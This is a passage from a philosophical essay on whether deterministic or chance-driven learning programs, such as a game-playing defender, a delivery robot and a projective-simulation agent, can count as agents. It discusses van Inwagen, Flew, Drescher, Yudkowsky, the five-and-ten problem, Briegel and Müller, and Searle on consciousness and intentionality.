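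The problem remains when the undetermined event happens inside the agent. In another of van Inwagen's examples, Jane will either confess a lie or keep silent, depending on which way a pulse in her brain goes at a fork between two nerve pathways. Nothing determines which way it goes, so Jane can't steer it. If she did something that made it go left, its going left would be determined. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo makes a related case, which he calls the Assimilation Argument. He contends that people who believe in undetermined free actions can't plausibly distinguish them from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as exercises of free will. The defender's moves are openly randomised, so on this argument an undetermined human choice would be hard to distinguish from them.

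Van Inwagen thinks that free will plainly exists and that one of his two arguments must therefore contain a mistake. As Babakhanian explains, he suspects the argument about chance, but he calls free will a mystery because he can't say where the mistake is. Others have tried to find it by describing how a decision could emerge from many small random steps inside an agent.

### Why the problem extends to cats

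Every event is either determined by what came before or not, so the two arguments together cover all the possibilities. They are about free will, but a similar pair threatens something much simpler, called attributable agency. Suppose a cat touches a book and it falls off a table. She has attributable agency if the fall can be credited to her, and not just to her body as one of its causes. If the state of the world before she was born already settled that the book would fall, she seems to have contributed no more than a domino in the middle of a row. If the fall was left to chance, it doesn't seem to be her doing either.

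This is the agency dilemma. People cannot avoid it by giving up grand claims about human freedom, because it does not depend on reasons, reflection or blame. It applies to the cat and the guard as much as to the defender, so someone who wants to exclude only programs cannot use it.

### From "applies to nothing" to "useless"

It is consistent to accept the agency dilemma and say that there are no agents. The word "agent" might still be useful. Patent examiners use the term "perpetual motion machine" for something they reject, although no machine can run for ever without a source of energy. People may even need a belief that is never true. Van Inwagen imagines someone in a room with one door, who is wondering whether to leave when she hears a click that may have been the lock. She can decide whether to try the door, but she can't go on deciding whether to leave, because she no longer believes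 that leaving is possible. He infers that nobody could deliberate without believing that more than one course was open, so this belief might be indispensable even if free will were impossible.

Whether "agent" would be useless if it applied to nothing therefore depends on what people use the word for. They often use it, or ordinary verbs such as "push" and "block", to sort events by how they came about. If you find the book on the floor, the cat may have pushed it off the table, or somebody may have stumbled and knocked her against it. Her body was a cause of the fall either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to keep the book on the table. If she pushed it, she may well do so again, and a toy might distract her. If somebody knocked her into it, a toy won't help, and that person should be more careful. The two cases differ physically, so the distinction holds whether or not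 determinism is true.

People can sort the defender's moves in the same way. The defender may block the door because a left arrow led, through its weights, to a move left. Alternatively, a technician may have dragged it across the screen, or a fault may have jammed its output at "left". Changing the rewards would eventually change how often its weights lead it to block the door, but would not affect the technician or the fault.

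Someone who gives up the word "agent" will still need to distinguish a cat that pushes from a cat that somebody pushes. Suppose he uses the word "source" instead. He can't then deny that the trained defender is the source of its blocks on the ground that it obeys physical law, because the cat obeys it too. The uselessness dilemma is strongest here, and it no longer depends on the claim that an empty word is useless. A sceptic who denies that anything is an agent loses the contrast he wanted to draw between programs and people.

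But being able to sort events in this way is weak evidence of agency. It can be just as helpful to know whether a thermostat or a person turned on the heating, and if that made the thermostat an agent, almost everything would be one.

### Flew's argument from standard cases

Some philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century thought that ordinary language could do more than this, and prove that the sceptic is wrong. Their method is called the paradigm case argument, a paradigm case being a model example of the kind people use to explain a word. The British philosopher Antony Flew applied it to free will. He argued that we can teach the phrase "of his own free will" by referring to a man who, under no social pressure, marries the woman he wants to marry. If the phrase means that sort of thing, no argument could show that nobody ever acts of his own free will. The Internet Encyclopedia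 of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* reconstructs the argument in the two-step form that Flew had reached by 1982:

1. As a plain matter of fact, some men marry the women they love and want to marry, without threats, pressure or compulsion.
2. Such cases are paradigm cases of free action.
3. Therefore, there are free actions.

One could argue in a parallel way that there are agents, because cats sometimes push books off tables when nobody has pushed the cat, and we use just such cases to teach a child what "the cat did it" means.

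Flew at first tried to derive the conclusion from the meaning of the phrase alone. Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, objected that the same reasoning would prove that miracles exist. "Miracle" is a meaningful word, but people can learn it from a definition or from imagined events, such as a man reviving after being dead for a month. The two-step form avoids this problem because its first premise requires that the cases really happened.

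"Witch" is a harder example, because people could point to real women. In early modern Europe, courts convicted women of witchcraft, and a child could have learned the word by having one of them pointed out. By the standards of the time these women were model examples, but none of them was a witch, because a witch was supposed to do harm by magic and nobody could. Here the second premise fails. Watkins makes a similar point about "spy". People convicted of spying are the obvious examples of spies, yet every verdict could conceivably have been mistaken.

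He concludes that the argument fails however one understands its examples. If the examples define the word, then "the man who marries the woman of his choice acts freely" is true by definition and so can't refute anyone. If they only illustrate the word, the sceptic can still question them. The cat seems to be an illustration. If a vet found that her paw had jerked in a seizure, we would stop saying that she pushed the book, however typical the case had looked.

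The sceptic can also explain why we talk of agents without supposing that we are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pervasive human tendency to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, even the behaviour of animated objects. Just as fear produced talk of witches, this tendency may produce our talk of agents.

Watkins also discusses the word "solid", which suggests a way to decide. The philosopher Susan Stebbing had insisted, against the physicist Arthur Eddington, that desks are solid whatever physics has discovered about them. Watkins thought she had made her claim a tautology by using "solid" to mean "of the consistency of such things as desks". But her reply had some merit. People who learned that a desk is mostly empty space gave up a belief about what solid things are like inside, but they kept the word because it still distinguished things they could lean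 on from things they couldn't. When people stopped believing in magic, they had no such reason to keep calling anyone a witch, since the accused women had never differed from their neighbours in a way that explained the dead cattle. "Agent" resembles "solid" because, even if we give up the idea that an agent's movements escape physical law, the cat that pushes the book still differs from the cat that somebody knocks into it.

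A sceptic may reply that he means something else by "agent". He is entitled to his own meaning, but *Paradigm-Case Argument*, an encyclopedia article, points out that a sceptical conclusion is much less shocking if it is true only in a special sense of the words. Van Inwagen and Flew may disagree less than they appear to, because they use "free will" in different senses. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen remarks that "I did it of my own free will" ordinarily means only that nobody forced me, whereas he uses "free will" as a technical term for being able to take either of two courses. Flew's bridegroom could therefore have married of his own free will in the everyday sense even if he was never able to refuse.

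Philosophy Now's *Human Agency and Natural Necessity* argues that creatures could acquire the notions of choice and necessity only from experience, by choosing between alternatives and by meeting things wholly beyond their control. It treats this as a decisive objection to universal determinism. But people can acquire a notion from a misleading experience. Van Inwagen points out that even in a determined world the future could look open to us, because we see so few of the causes at work.

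Flew's argument gives us a reason to keep a useful concept, but it does not prove that anything is an agent in the sense the sceptic denies. The uselessness dilemma doesn't prove this either. It removes one ground for refusing agency to programs, but it doesn't show that any program is an agent, because things that are not agents, such as a shelf that jams a door, also obey physical law.

### Ways out of the dilemma

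Someone who wants to count people but not programs as agents can deny that people are wholly physical. If an immaterial soul or will intervenes in the brain, physical law covers everything the defender does but not everything the guard does. This avoids the uselessness dilemma, but it requires an exception to physical law, and nobody has yet found one. The cat would not be an agent either, unless she also has an immaterial soul or will.

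Appealing to an immaterial mind doesn't clearly solve the problem of chance either. Thomas Aquinas held that the intellect and the will are not powers of any bodily organ. Some of his modern followers trace free choice to the intellect, whose practical judgements the available reasons don't determine. Others trace it to the will, which chooses among several reasonable courses. Babakhanian argues that neither account overcomes the replay argument. On his view, if God replays an immaterial will's decision a thousand times, its choices will settle into some proportion, just as Alice's did.

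Some philosophers reply that Alice herself, and not any event inside her, causes her decision. Van Inwagen says that he doesn't understand this idea, called agent causation, and that appealing to it explains one mystery by another. Even if agent causation exists, its supporters reserve it for thinking or rational beings. They would then be excluding the defender because it doesn't think, rather than because it obeys physical law.

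Another way out of the dilemma is to say that design by another mind removes agency in a way that natural causes do not. Stories about manipulated people make this view attractive. In four cases by the philosopher Derk Pereboom, a man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way, and in the third, his community trained him to do so. In the fourth, nobody has interfered, and Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Mele describes a goddess who assembles a fertilised egg in a deterministic world, knowing that the resulting person, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later and bring about an event she wants. Many people feel that Plum in the early cases, and perhaps Ernie, should not be blamed. A program's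 designers may seem to be in the same position as Plum's neuroscientists.

Pereboom uses his cases to argue that it makes no difference to responsibility whether the causes of an action include a designer, which is the opposite of what this escape needs. He thinks that no difference between one case and the next affects Plum's responsibility, so if Plum is not to blame in the first case, he is not to blame in the last. Some compatibilists do think that a manipulator makes a difference, and anyone who wants to exclude programs on this ground has to side with them. The cases are also about blame, which requires much more than minimal agency. Even someone who excuses Plum because of the neuroscientists will probably agree that he killed his victim. Similarly, a sheepdog herds sheep even though breeders have shaped it for herding.

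The comparison with Ernie is also inexact. The goddess knows what he will do and makes him so that he will do it, whereas the defender's designers need not have foreseen or wanted any particular move.

The last reply is to restrict agency to conscious or living things. This avoids the dilemma but gives up the original objection, since a conscious guard and a bacterium both obey physical law as strictly as the program does. Anyone who requires consciousness has to explain what feeling contributes to making a movement the guard's own, if physics already accounts for the movement. If the requirement is life, they have to explain why a bacterium that swims towards sugar does something, while a program that has learned to block a door does not.

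## How a physical system makes a decision

If something that obeys physical law can decide, we should be able to point to the physical process by which it does so. For example, a small delivery robot at a fork has to take route A or route B, and its program has a map with an estimated travel time for each. The program scores each route by subtracting the estimated minutes from 10. The map shows roadworks on A, which raise its estimate to 7 minutes, while the estimate for B is 5, so A scores 3 and B scores 5. The program compares the two scores, the result switches on the motor that turns the robot right, and the robot takes B. Nothing in the program is random. Without the roadworks on the map, the estimate for A would have been 3 minutes and its score 7, so the robot would have turned left.

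### What the comparison does

The comparison produces the turn in the sense that the turn depends on it. An engineer can check this by changing only A's stored score, from 3 to 7, then rerunning the program and seeing whether the turn changes. A second robot might calculate the same scores and show them on a display, but be wired to turn right at every fork. It would also take B, but changing the score would change only the display. A sceptic who says only that both robots obey physical law misses this difference.

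This test can mislead. Suppose a technician is watching the first robot and would grab the wheel if A came out ahead, so the robot would take B whatever the scores were. A doesn't come out ahead, so the technician does nothing and the comparison still turns the robot. Whether the comparison made the decision depends on which process actually ran, and what would have happened with other scores is only evidence about that.

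"The robot could have taken A" can mean two things. One is that it could have taken A given exactly the same map, program and laws of physics, which is false if the hardware leaves nothing to chance. The other is that it would have taken A if A had scored higher, which is true. The same is not true of a route C that runs through a locked gate. If C had scored 9, the robot would have driven up to the gate and stopped. Someone who wants the robot to use A has to change the map or the scoring, but to get it through C they would have to unlock the gate.

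The second reading gives a determined system alternatives in a sense that makes a practical difference. It doesn't refute the consequence argument, which is about the first reading.

### Choice machines

In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) calls systems like the delivery robot choice machines and contrasts them with situation-action machines. A passage on ArtsJournal compares a situation-action machine to a person who keeps a list of rules in their wallet and consults it for important decisions, following the rules without knowing the reasons for them. A choice machine works out what would happen if it took different actions and chooses according to how much it values the results.

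By this standard the defender in the invasion game is a situation-action machine. Its list contains probabilities, and rewards change them, but it never computes what a move would lead to. A program can therefore learn without choosing, as the defender does, or choose without having learned anything, as the delivery robot does. R-Max, which builds a model of its surroundings and searches ahead, does both. The Q-learner in the two rooms is harder to classify, because it compares its exits by their estimated totals but does not predict what lies behind either one.

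A long enough list could imitate the robot perfectly. If the robot's map has ten roads, each either clear or blocked, there are 1,024 possible maps, and a list with an entry for each could reproduce every turn. But the list is harder to update when the goal changes. If the owner starts to prefer quiet streets to fast ones, an engineer can adjust all the robot's turns by changing the scoring rule once, whereas somebody would have to go through the list entry by entry.

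In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher imagines a virtual world in which a computer program fixes everything that will ever happen. An agent in this world works out that moving one way would get it some fruit and moving the other way would take it over a cliff, so it moves toward the fruit. Drescher argues that the agent makes a choice even though the outcome was already settled, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the total was already settled. The agent's reasoning keeps it from going over the cliff, and an agent that gave up reasoning because the future was fixed would get less fruit.

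### "Could" as a label inside the process

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to explain the word "could" by describing a simple planner. The planner has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. It labels the starting state reachable, then gives the same label to every state that an action would lead to from a reachable state, and continues until it has labeled the goal. It labels the actions themselves reachable automatically, because the search could not begin otherwise. A driver in San Jose who knows the way to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, can work out that Berkeley is reachable without setting off. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that "I could do that" expresses how it feels to have found a chain of actions leading to the outcome.

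Before the planner can select B, it has to work out what would follow from selecting A and from selecting B. It will select only one of them, but it can't tell which until it has finished. Yudkowsky therefore accepts both "I could jump off that cliff" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump off that cliff". The first means that he would go over if he wanted to, and the second is true if his brain is such that he will not want to. He distinguishes this use of "could" from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability and doesn't mean that he could have one whenever he liked.

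Van Inwagen held that nobody can deliberate without believing that more than one course of action is open. Yudkowsky's account allows this belief to be true even in a deterministic world, because the belief is about which actions the deliberation has found to be reachable.

One commenter on the post objected that Mars could then be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which only means that Mars could be somewhere else if Mars were different. But nothing in Mars represents or compares other positions, whereas the robot's score of 3 for A is a physical state that helped to turn its wheels. Another commenter, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, pointed out that people may never think of most of the things they could do. To allow for this, "reachable" has to cover what the search would find if it got that far, as well as what it has found. Yudkowsky replied to other critics that one can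 make a choice even if it was physically impossible to choose differently.

A well-known problem for "she could have done it if she had chosen to" concerns phobias. As Schwarz notes in *The Mystery of Agency*, many philosophers follow Keith Lehrer in thinking that someone with a severe fear of spiders can't even choose to touch one. It may still be true that she would touch it if she chose to, so this conditional isn't enough to show that she could. The delivery robot could have a similar fault. Suppose a bug makes its program crash whenever A scores higher than B. It remains true that the robot would take A if it selected A, but it can never select A. The conditional about scores detects the fault, since the buggy robot would not have taken A if A had scored 7. So it is safer to explain what a program could have done by what its comparison would have delivered, given other scores, than by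 what it would have done if it had chosen differently. (Schwarz himself doubts that phobias remove options. He thinks they make the options extremely unattractive, in which case the woman could touch the spider after all.)

### Dennett and the size of the agent

Dennett has argued since the 1980s that free will is compatible with determinism. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he argues that we can have the varieties of free will "worth wanting" in a determined world. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, depending on their neighbours. Each state of the grid determines the next, yet he thinks we can describe some of what happens there as the work of agents.

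He also complains that philosophers often define the agent too narrowly and then wonder how it could make any difference. If the agent in the delivery robot were separate from the robot's map, scores and comparison, it would have nothing left to do. If the robot includes all of these, then the robot turns the wheels when the comparison does.

Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, share Dennett's complaint about point-sized agents but reject compatibilism. Hans Briegel is a physicist who co-invented projective simulation, and Thomas Müller is a philosopher. They say they have not yet seen a successful rebuttal of the consequence argument. They add that physics gives us excellent reasons to think the world is not deterministic, so an account of agency for determined worlds would be useless in ours. This second objection goes too far, because the delivery robot's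 comparison turns its wheels whether or not atoms elsewhere decay at random, and an account of how it does so can be correct in either kind of world.

### A program that can reason about its own code

Drescher and Yudkowsky both describe a program that works out what would happen if it did something it is not going to do. The delivery robot can do this easily because its map contains roads but not its own program. This is harder for a program that can study its own code. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* points out that a deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, and it is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another.

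One approach is to let the program prove theorems about itself. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a program that searches for theorems of the form "if I do this, I get that" and then takes the action whose theorem gives the best outcome. The program does only one thing, so most of these theorems have false premises, but it makes the premise of the chosen theorem true by acting on it.

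Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can go wrong. In their five-and-ten problem, a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It has the source code of its whole world, including its own. The world is very simple, and pays out whatever the program takes. The program spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the 5 would pay some amount and taking the 10 would pay less. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10 by default. It seems obvious that there is no such proof to find, but consider this sentence, S:

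If the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0.

In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The trouble then develops as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. With enough time, the program finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program did not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, simply because its "if" clause is false.
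4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The program can work this out too.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

The program makes no logical mistake. It never takes the 10, so the statement "if it takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense. More computing time only makes the program more certain to find this proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious.

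They consider several repairs. The program could search for proofs about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. This works in the simple world, where there is a very short proof that taking the 10 yields 10. But in a more complicated world that behaves the same way, the spurious proof may be shorter. Making the program slightly unsure of its own behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. It might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, conclude that turning right would be disastrous, and always turn left for that reason alone.

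A more promising repair is to make the program take every action now and then. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each action leads to. The defender already does this, because its rule never lowers the probability of a move to zero. Learning by trial gives the defender a modest advantage over a program that only proves theorems, but only in situations that recur.

There is still no agreed theory of what a program should suppose when it considers an action that it can prove it won't take. Functional decision theory, a recent account of rational choice, needs such a theory, but even its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one, as Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The program that takes the 5 chooses badly, but it still compares two amounts and acts on the result, so its failure gives no reason to deny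 that it chooses.

### Treating one's options as uncaused

The delivery robot avoids the five-and-ten problem because it leaves itself out of its model. Schwarz argues that people do much the same, and that this is puzzling. In his example, Jack needs to get to town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be silly to tell him to hire it on the ground that he would then be rich. When we weigh an option, we consider its effects and ignore what would have caused us to choose it. We treat the choice as if it had no causes, although we know it does.

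In a sharper version of the puzzle, another of his characters, Jocasta, believes that the universe follows certain deterministic laws. Somebody asks her whether it does, and since she wants to tell the truth, she says yes. This is clearly the right choice, so "no" should be the answer that would have been false. But those laws and the past together determine that she says yes, so to imagine her saying no, we have to change one or the other. If we change the laws, "no" would have been true. We could keep the laws and change the past instead, but then the same problem arises when somebody asks her about a past event that would have been different. We want to vary only her answer while holding the laws and the past fixed, and determinism doesn't allow that.

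To explain why we think like this, Schwarz designs a robot. A current in its red wire usually raises its left arm, but if the robot is next to a wall, the same current presses the arm against it. The robot may not know whether a wall is there, so "raise the left arm" is a poor description of what it can choose. Schwarz instead gives it a set of basic commands, X1, X2 and so on, and has it learn by trial and error what usually follows each one. Choosing X2 activates the red wire. The robot's database records the likely effects of X2 but not its causes. Otherwise, the robot might choose X2 merely because it associated X2 with a more pleasant past. To the robot, its commands therefore appear to have no causes.

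Schwarz suspects that evolution has designed us in roughly this way. He concludes that the picture of choices as interventions from outside is a useful fiction, both for his robot and for us. In reality, a decision module sends a signal down a wire, or something similar happens in a brain.

The fiction barely weakens the claim that such a system decides. The robot's choice depends on its predictions about what follows X2, and those predictions can be perfectly accurate. Its database does not include where X2 comes from, but it can omit this without containing anything false.

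Drescher thinks that it is sometimes right to reason backwards from a present action to the past. He defines a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if its state then, together with the laws of physics, leads to his right hand being up now. The past had this property if he raises his hand and lacked it if he lowers it. He says he has as much choice about the property as about his hand, though he doesn't claim to change or cause the past. If he is right, some facts about the distant past are not untouchable in van Inwagen's sense. Drescher needs a rule that permits this inference but forbids the one from Jack's limousine to Jack's wealth, and he admits that his talk doesn't give a full theory of it.

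### Deciding by a random walk

Chance plays no part in the delivery robot's decision, but it can have large effects in other systems. Briegel and Müller mention online casinos that advertise their use of quantum random numbers, where the path of a single photon can affect which cards a player gets. An account of deciding should also cover systems in which chance makes a visible difference. These systems again raise the other half of the agency dilemma, the claim that whatever is left to chance is not the agent's doing.

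Briegel and Müller use the full version of projective simulation to explain how a physical system can make a decision. The program's memory is a network of "clips", fragments of past experience that they compare to very short sequences from a film. Whatever the program perceives excites one clip. The excitation then jumps at random between linked clips, with probabilities set by the weights of the links, until it reaches a clip that triggers a movement. If the movement brings a reward, every link along the path becomes stronger. The program also makes new clips by varying and combining old ones, so the excitation can pass through episodes that never happened. The random jumps take place in memory before the program moves, so they let it run through alternatives, whereas randomness in the motors would make its behaviour erratic.

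Suppose that, in a small network, a left arrow excites clip 1, which has a link of weight 6 to clip 2 and one of weight 4 to clip 3. From clip 2, the weights are 9 for moving left and 1 for moving right. From clip 3, they are 3 for left and 7 for right. The probability of moving left is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.66. If the walk goes through clip 2 to the left and the program blocks the attacker, the reward adds 1 to both links on the path, raising their weights to 7 and 10. The probability of moving left at the next left arrow then rises to about 0.69.

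Briegel and Müller motivate the design by describing how a person's thoughts drift. Remembering a son's birthday party leads to a friend who missed it with a broken leg, then to the friend's parents, who work on Wall Street, and on to pensions and savings. But they state in a note that the model assumes no form of consciousness and that the program therefore makes no conscious choice. They use "options" to mean only alternatives in the program's memory that it can explore before it moves. These options are more primitive than the delivery robot's, because the walk need not score anything and can end at the first clip that sets off a movement.

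### The reply to the replay argument

If this round were replayed a thousand times, the program would move left about 660 times. The sceptic concludes that its actual move left was a chance event for which it deserves no credit. Briegel and Müller give three answers.

Their first reply is that the sceptic treats the agent as a point. The program gets from arrow to move through many steps, each of which plays a part in how it uses its memory. The event looks like a coin toss when those steps are described as a single leap. They concede that in the simplest version one can multiply the probabilities along each path and add the products, as in the sum that gave 0.66. But the program doesn't calculate that number and then toss a coin weighted to match it. The number summarises the process from outside and leaves out the memory that drives it.

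The second answer is that the behaviour makes sense because the probabilities result from the program's past actions and their outcomes. A trained program will almost certainly take an action if it is the only one that brings a high reward, though its moves may stay random if the choice doesn't affect the reward. Those who give this answer grant that nobody can explain why the walk went to clip 2 rather than clip 3 on a particular occasion, but one can still explain why a walk that starts from a left arrow usually ends in a move to the left.

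Finally, Briegel and Müller question whether the replay makes sense for something that constantly interacts with its surroundings. In one replay, a cosmic ray might strike the program and alter its probabilities. This is the least convincing of their three answers. In van Inwagen's story, God returns the whole universe to its earlier state, so the replays would already reflect any chance of a cosmic ray. Briegel and Müller don't want to rest their case on this answer alone.

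The first answer also has a gap. Van Inwagen's Jane could not steer a single pulse at a fork in her brain, and it is hard to see how a program that can't steer any one step of its walk could steer ten. More steps do give the program's own past a larger role, since each step depends on weights shaped by its earlier results. That seems a reasonable ground for crediting the program with the move, as we credit the cat with pushing the book. But it doesn't give the program the power to settle which way an undetermined event goes, which is what van Inwagen was looking for in free will.

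This defence fits the basic defender less well than the full model. The basic defender goes from arrow to move in one random draw, which is the direct leap that Briegel and Müller say the full model does not make. Only their second answer applies to it, because its weights also record its history. They find something "fishy" about crediting an agent with the result of a coin toss. Yet in a footnote about choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream, they say that the choice is the agent's own even if it flips a coin to decide. If the footnote is right, the number of steps matters less than the history behind them, and the basic defender's blocks can be its own too.

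### Whether the chance has to be real

Briegel and Müller concede that if pseudo-random numbers drive the walk, the program will "show similar behavior in most situations". They suggest that this might help compatibilists make sense of agency in a determined world.

Suppose two copies of the program have the same clips and weights, but one takes its random numbers from radioactive decay while the other calculates them by a fixed rule. Both have an inner process with many steps, and in both the probabilities depend on the results of earlier moves. So the first two answers to the replay argument apply equally to both. It is reasonable to credit the program with its moves because of its memory and history, and neither requires real chance.

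Briegel and Müller reply that a fixed rule underlying the random walk would be incidental to the machinery and add nothing to our understanding of what the program does, whereas the random walk is essential to how the program develops. This is a fair point about explanation, but a compatibilist can use it too. If the best explanation of the program's moves leaves out the rule that determines them, that rule is a poor reason to deny that the moves are the program's own.

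Real chance matters when somebody is trying to predict the program. An attacker who knew the fixed rule and its starting value could calculate the defender's every move in advance, but not if the numbers came from radioactive decay. Briegel and Müller note that people have broken several encryption systems that relied on pseudo-random numbers, and that cockroaches seem to benefit from fleeing in directions their predators can't foresee. These examples show that unpredictability helps against an opponent, but they don't show that a cockroach must be unpredictable to count as running away.

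Müller and Briegel have since argued, in *A stochastic process model for free agency under indeterminism* (2018), that free agency, which they attribute to many animals, can exist in an undetermined world. This does not rule out agency in a determined world. Their open-access book, *Projective Simulation in Action* (2025), goes further and presents indeterminism, quantum indeterminism in particular, as "a key resource" for agency in general. It also examines how one could build the model physically and extend it with quantum mechanics, and discusses the bodies that agents need and QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that gives agents a central role in the theory. Briegel and Müller do not claim to have settled what human agency rests on. Schmidtke's notice for the University of Konstanz, *Can a quantum system have agency?* (2025), reports that they see quantum indeterminism as key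 for genuine agency, and lists artificial systems among the possible agents.

If a "key" resource is one that is useful but not indispensable, the concession about pseudo-random numbers is harmless. If "key" means that nothing can act without real chance, then one of the two copies acts and the other doesn't, and the answers to the replay argument can't explain why. Briegel and Müller would have to rely on the consequence argument, which is awkward to apply to an ordinary computer in an undetermined world. The starting value for the computer's pseudo-random numbers might depend on the exact moment someone switched it on. If chance affected that moment, the distant past did not settle the program's moves, even though everything after the switch followed a fixed rule.

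## The case that agency requires consciousness

The accounts of learning and deciding above don't require the defender or the delivery robot to feel anything. Some philosophers think this is a flaw in those accounts, but they disagree about what feeling would add. One answer is that no state can be about anything without consciousness, so an unfeeling program has no beliefs or desires to act on. Another is that an action needs somebody for whom its outcome matters. A third is that only a being that has felt something can understand right and wrong well enough to be responsible. These arguments are separate, and the third could succeed even if the defender really does block the door.

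### Whether an unfelt state can be about anything

A belief that the attacker will go left is about the attacker. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and beliefs, desires and perceptions have it as well as intentions. The standard theory of action explains actions by states with intentionality, so on that theory a program without such states performs no actions, however much it has learned.

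The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1992 that only beings capable of conscious thought have such states. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument, which begins with the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that the evening star is beautiful and have no opinion about the morning star. Searle calls the way a state presents its object its aspectual shape. In outline, he argues:

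1. Unconscious beliefs are really about things, because they explain what people do.
2. Whatever is really about a thing has an aspectual shape, so unconscious beliefs have one.
3. While a belief is unconscious, it is only a state of neurons, and neurons by themselves have no aspectual shape.
4. The belief must therefore get its shape from the conscious thought that it could become.
5. So every unconscious belief could become conscious.

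Searle can therefore allow that a sleeping woman believes that grass is green, since she would consciously think so if somebody woke her and asked. But the state that a left arrow produces in the defender could never become a conscious thought, so on Searle's view it isn't about the attacker or anything else. He had already argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, which he took to be a product of the causal features of brains.

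Most of the dispute is about step 3. Searle supports it with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a brain has the same causal links with rabbit parts as with rabbits. Those links therefore can't determine that a belief is about rabbits rather than their parts. The defender is a similar case. A left arrow goes together with both the attacker's moving left and a reward for going left, so it is unclear which of them the defender's state would be about.

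Physical facts can at least narrow down what a state is about. Suppose the attacker keeps to his pattern, but the experimenters start to reward the defender for going the opposite way. In time it will mostly go right when it receives a left arrow, although the attacker still goes left. Its habit depended on where the reward was, so its state was more plausibly about the reward than about the attacker. This test can't determine whether a state is about rabbits or rabbit parts, but it shows that a state's history, and what would change its effects, are relevant to its content. Dretske's theory of representation relies on facts of this kind.

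Kriegel points out that Searle never explains how a conscious thought gets its aspectual shape. If some subtle physical relation between the thinker's brain and rabbits provides it, an unconscious state might stand in the same relation. If nothing physical provides it, people are not wholly physical. Searle could reply that the physical property is consciousness, which unconscious states lack. But then some states of neurons would have an aspectual shape, contrary to step 3. Searle's conclusion might still be true, but this argument would no longer support it.

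Step 3 also conflicts with step 1. Prata, in *A Teoria Disposicional de Searle e o Problema da Causação Mental Inconsciente*, objects that Searle's argument is incompatible with unconscious mental causation. A man might go to the window because he believes, without thinking about it, that the evening star is out. If his neurons have no aspectual shape, it is hard to see how his belief about the evening star, as opposed to the morning star, could have made him go. Yet Searle accepted unconscious beliefs because they explain behaviour.

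### Aboutness that comes from experience

Searle's argument is an early defence of the phenomenal intentionality theory, which now has many supporters. The theory holds that consciousness is the source of aboutness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions. The strong version says that every state that is about something is conscious. The moderate version, which has more supporters, allows unconscious states to be about things if they get their content at least partly from conscious ones. The weak version says only that some states are about things because of what they feel like, which leaves open whether the states of a program that is not conscious could also be about things.

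Supporters often ask us to imagine a brain in a vat. A computer gives it exactly the stimulation that a normal brain gets while its owner lies on a beach. The brain in the vat seems to believe that it is on a beach, though it has never been near one. Links with real beaches can't explain this, so supporters conclude that experience does. But the two brains are exact physical duplicates, so they share their whole internal organisation as well as their experience, and the example alone can't show which of the two gives the belief its content. Supporters therefore need a further argument against explanations that appeal to organisation. Woodward argues very generally that causal relations alone cannot make a state about anything. By contrast, it is hard to conceive of someone who has a reddish experience without thereby representing red.

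Unconscious states are the theory's main difficulty. The blog post *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a nonstarter as a general account, because so much intentionality is unconscious. Some supporters accept that a sleeping person's belief about grass isn't about anything until she wakes and thinks of grass. Before that, they say, she is only disposed to have a thought with that content. Others follow Searle and say the disposition is enough to give the belief its content.

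The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a problem for this second answer. A man might sincerely deny being sexist and have impeccable conscious thoughts about women, yet consistently behave in sexist ways. It is natural to say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, even though he is disposed to have the opposite conscious thoughts. If that is right, what somebody believes depends partly on what they do, and a program can meet that part of the requirement.

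The theory also doesn't by itself show that an unfeeling believer is impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, the theory covers all the intentional states that actually exist but leaves room for possible ones that have nothing to do with consciousness. In later work, Kriegel proposed that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and fully informed, would be disposed to assign it that content. The relevant consciousness is then the interpreter's, which seems to allow the defender to have a belief about the attacker without feeling anything, if the interpreter would ascribe one.

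### Somebody for whom the outcome matters

A human guard who fails to stop an attacker may feel ashamed or lose his job, but when a learning program fails at the same task, its score stays the same. One could conclude that the program isn't trying to do anything, because it isn't conscious and success or failure doesn't matter to it.

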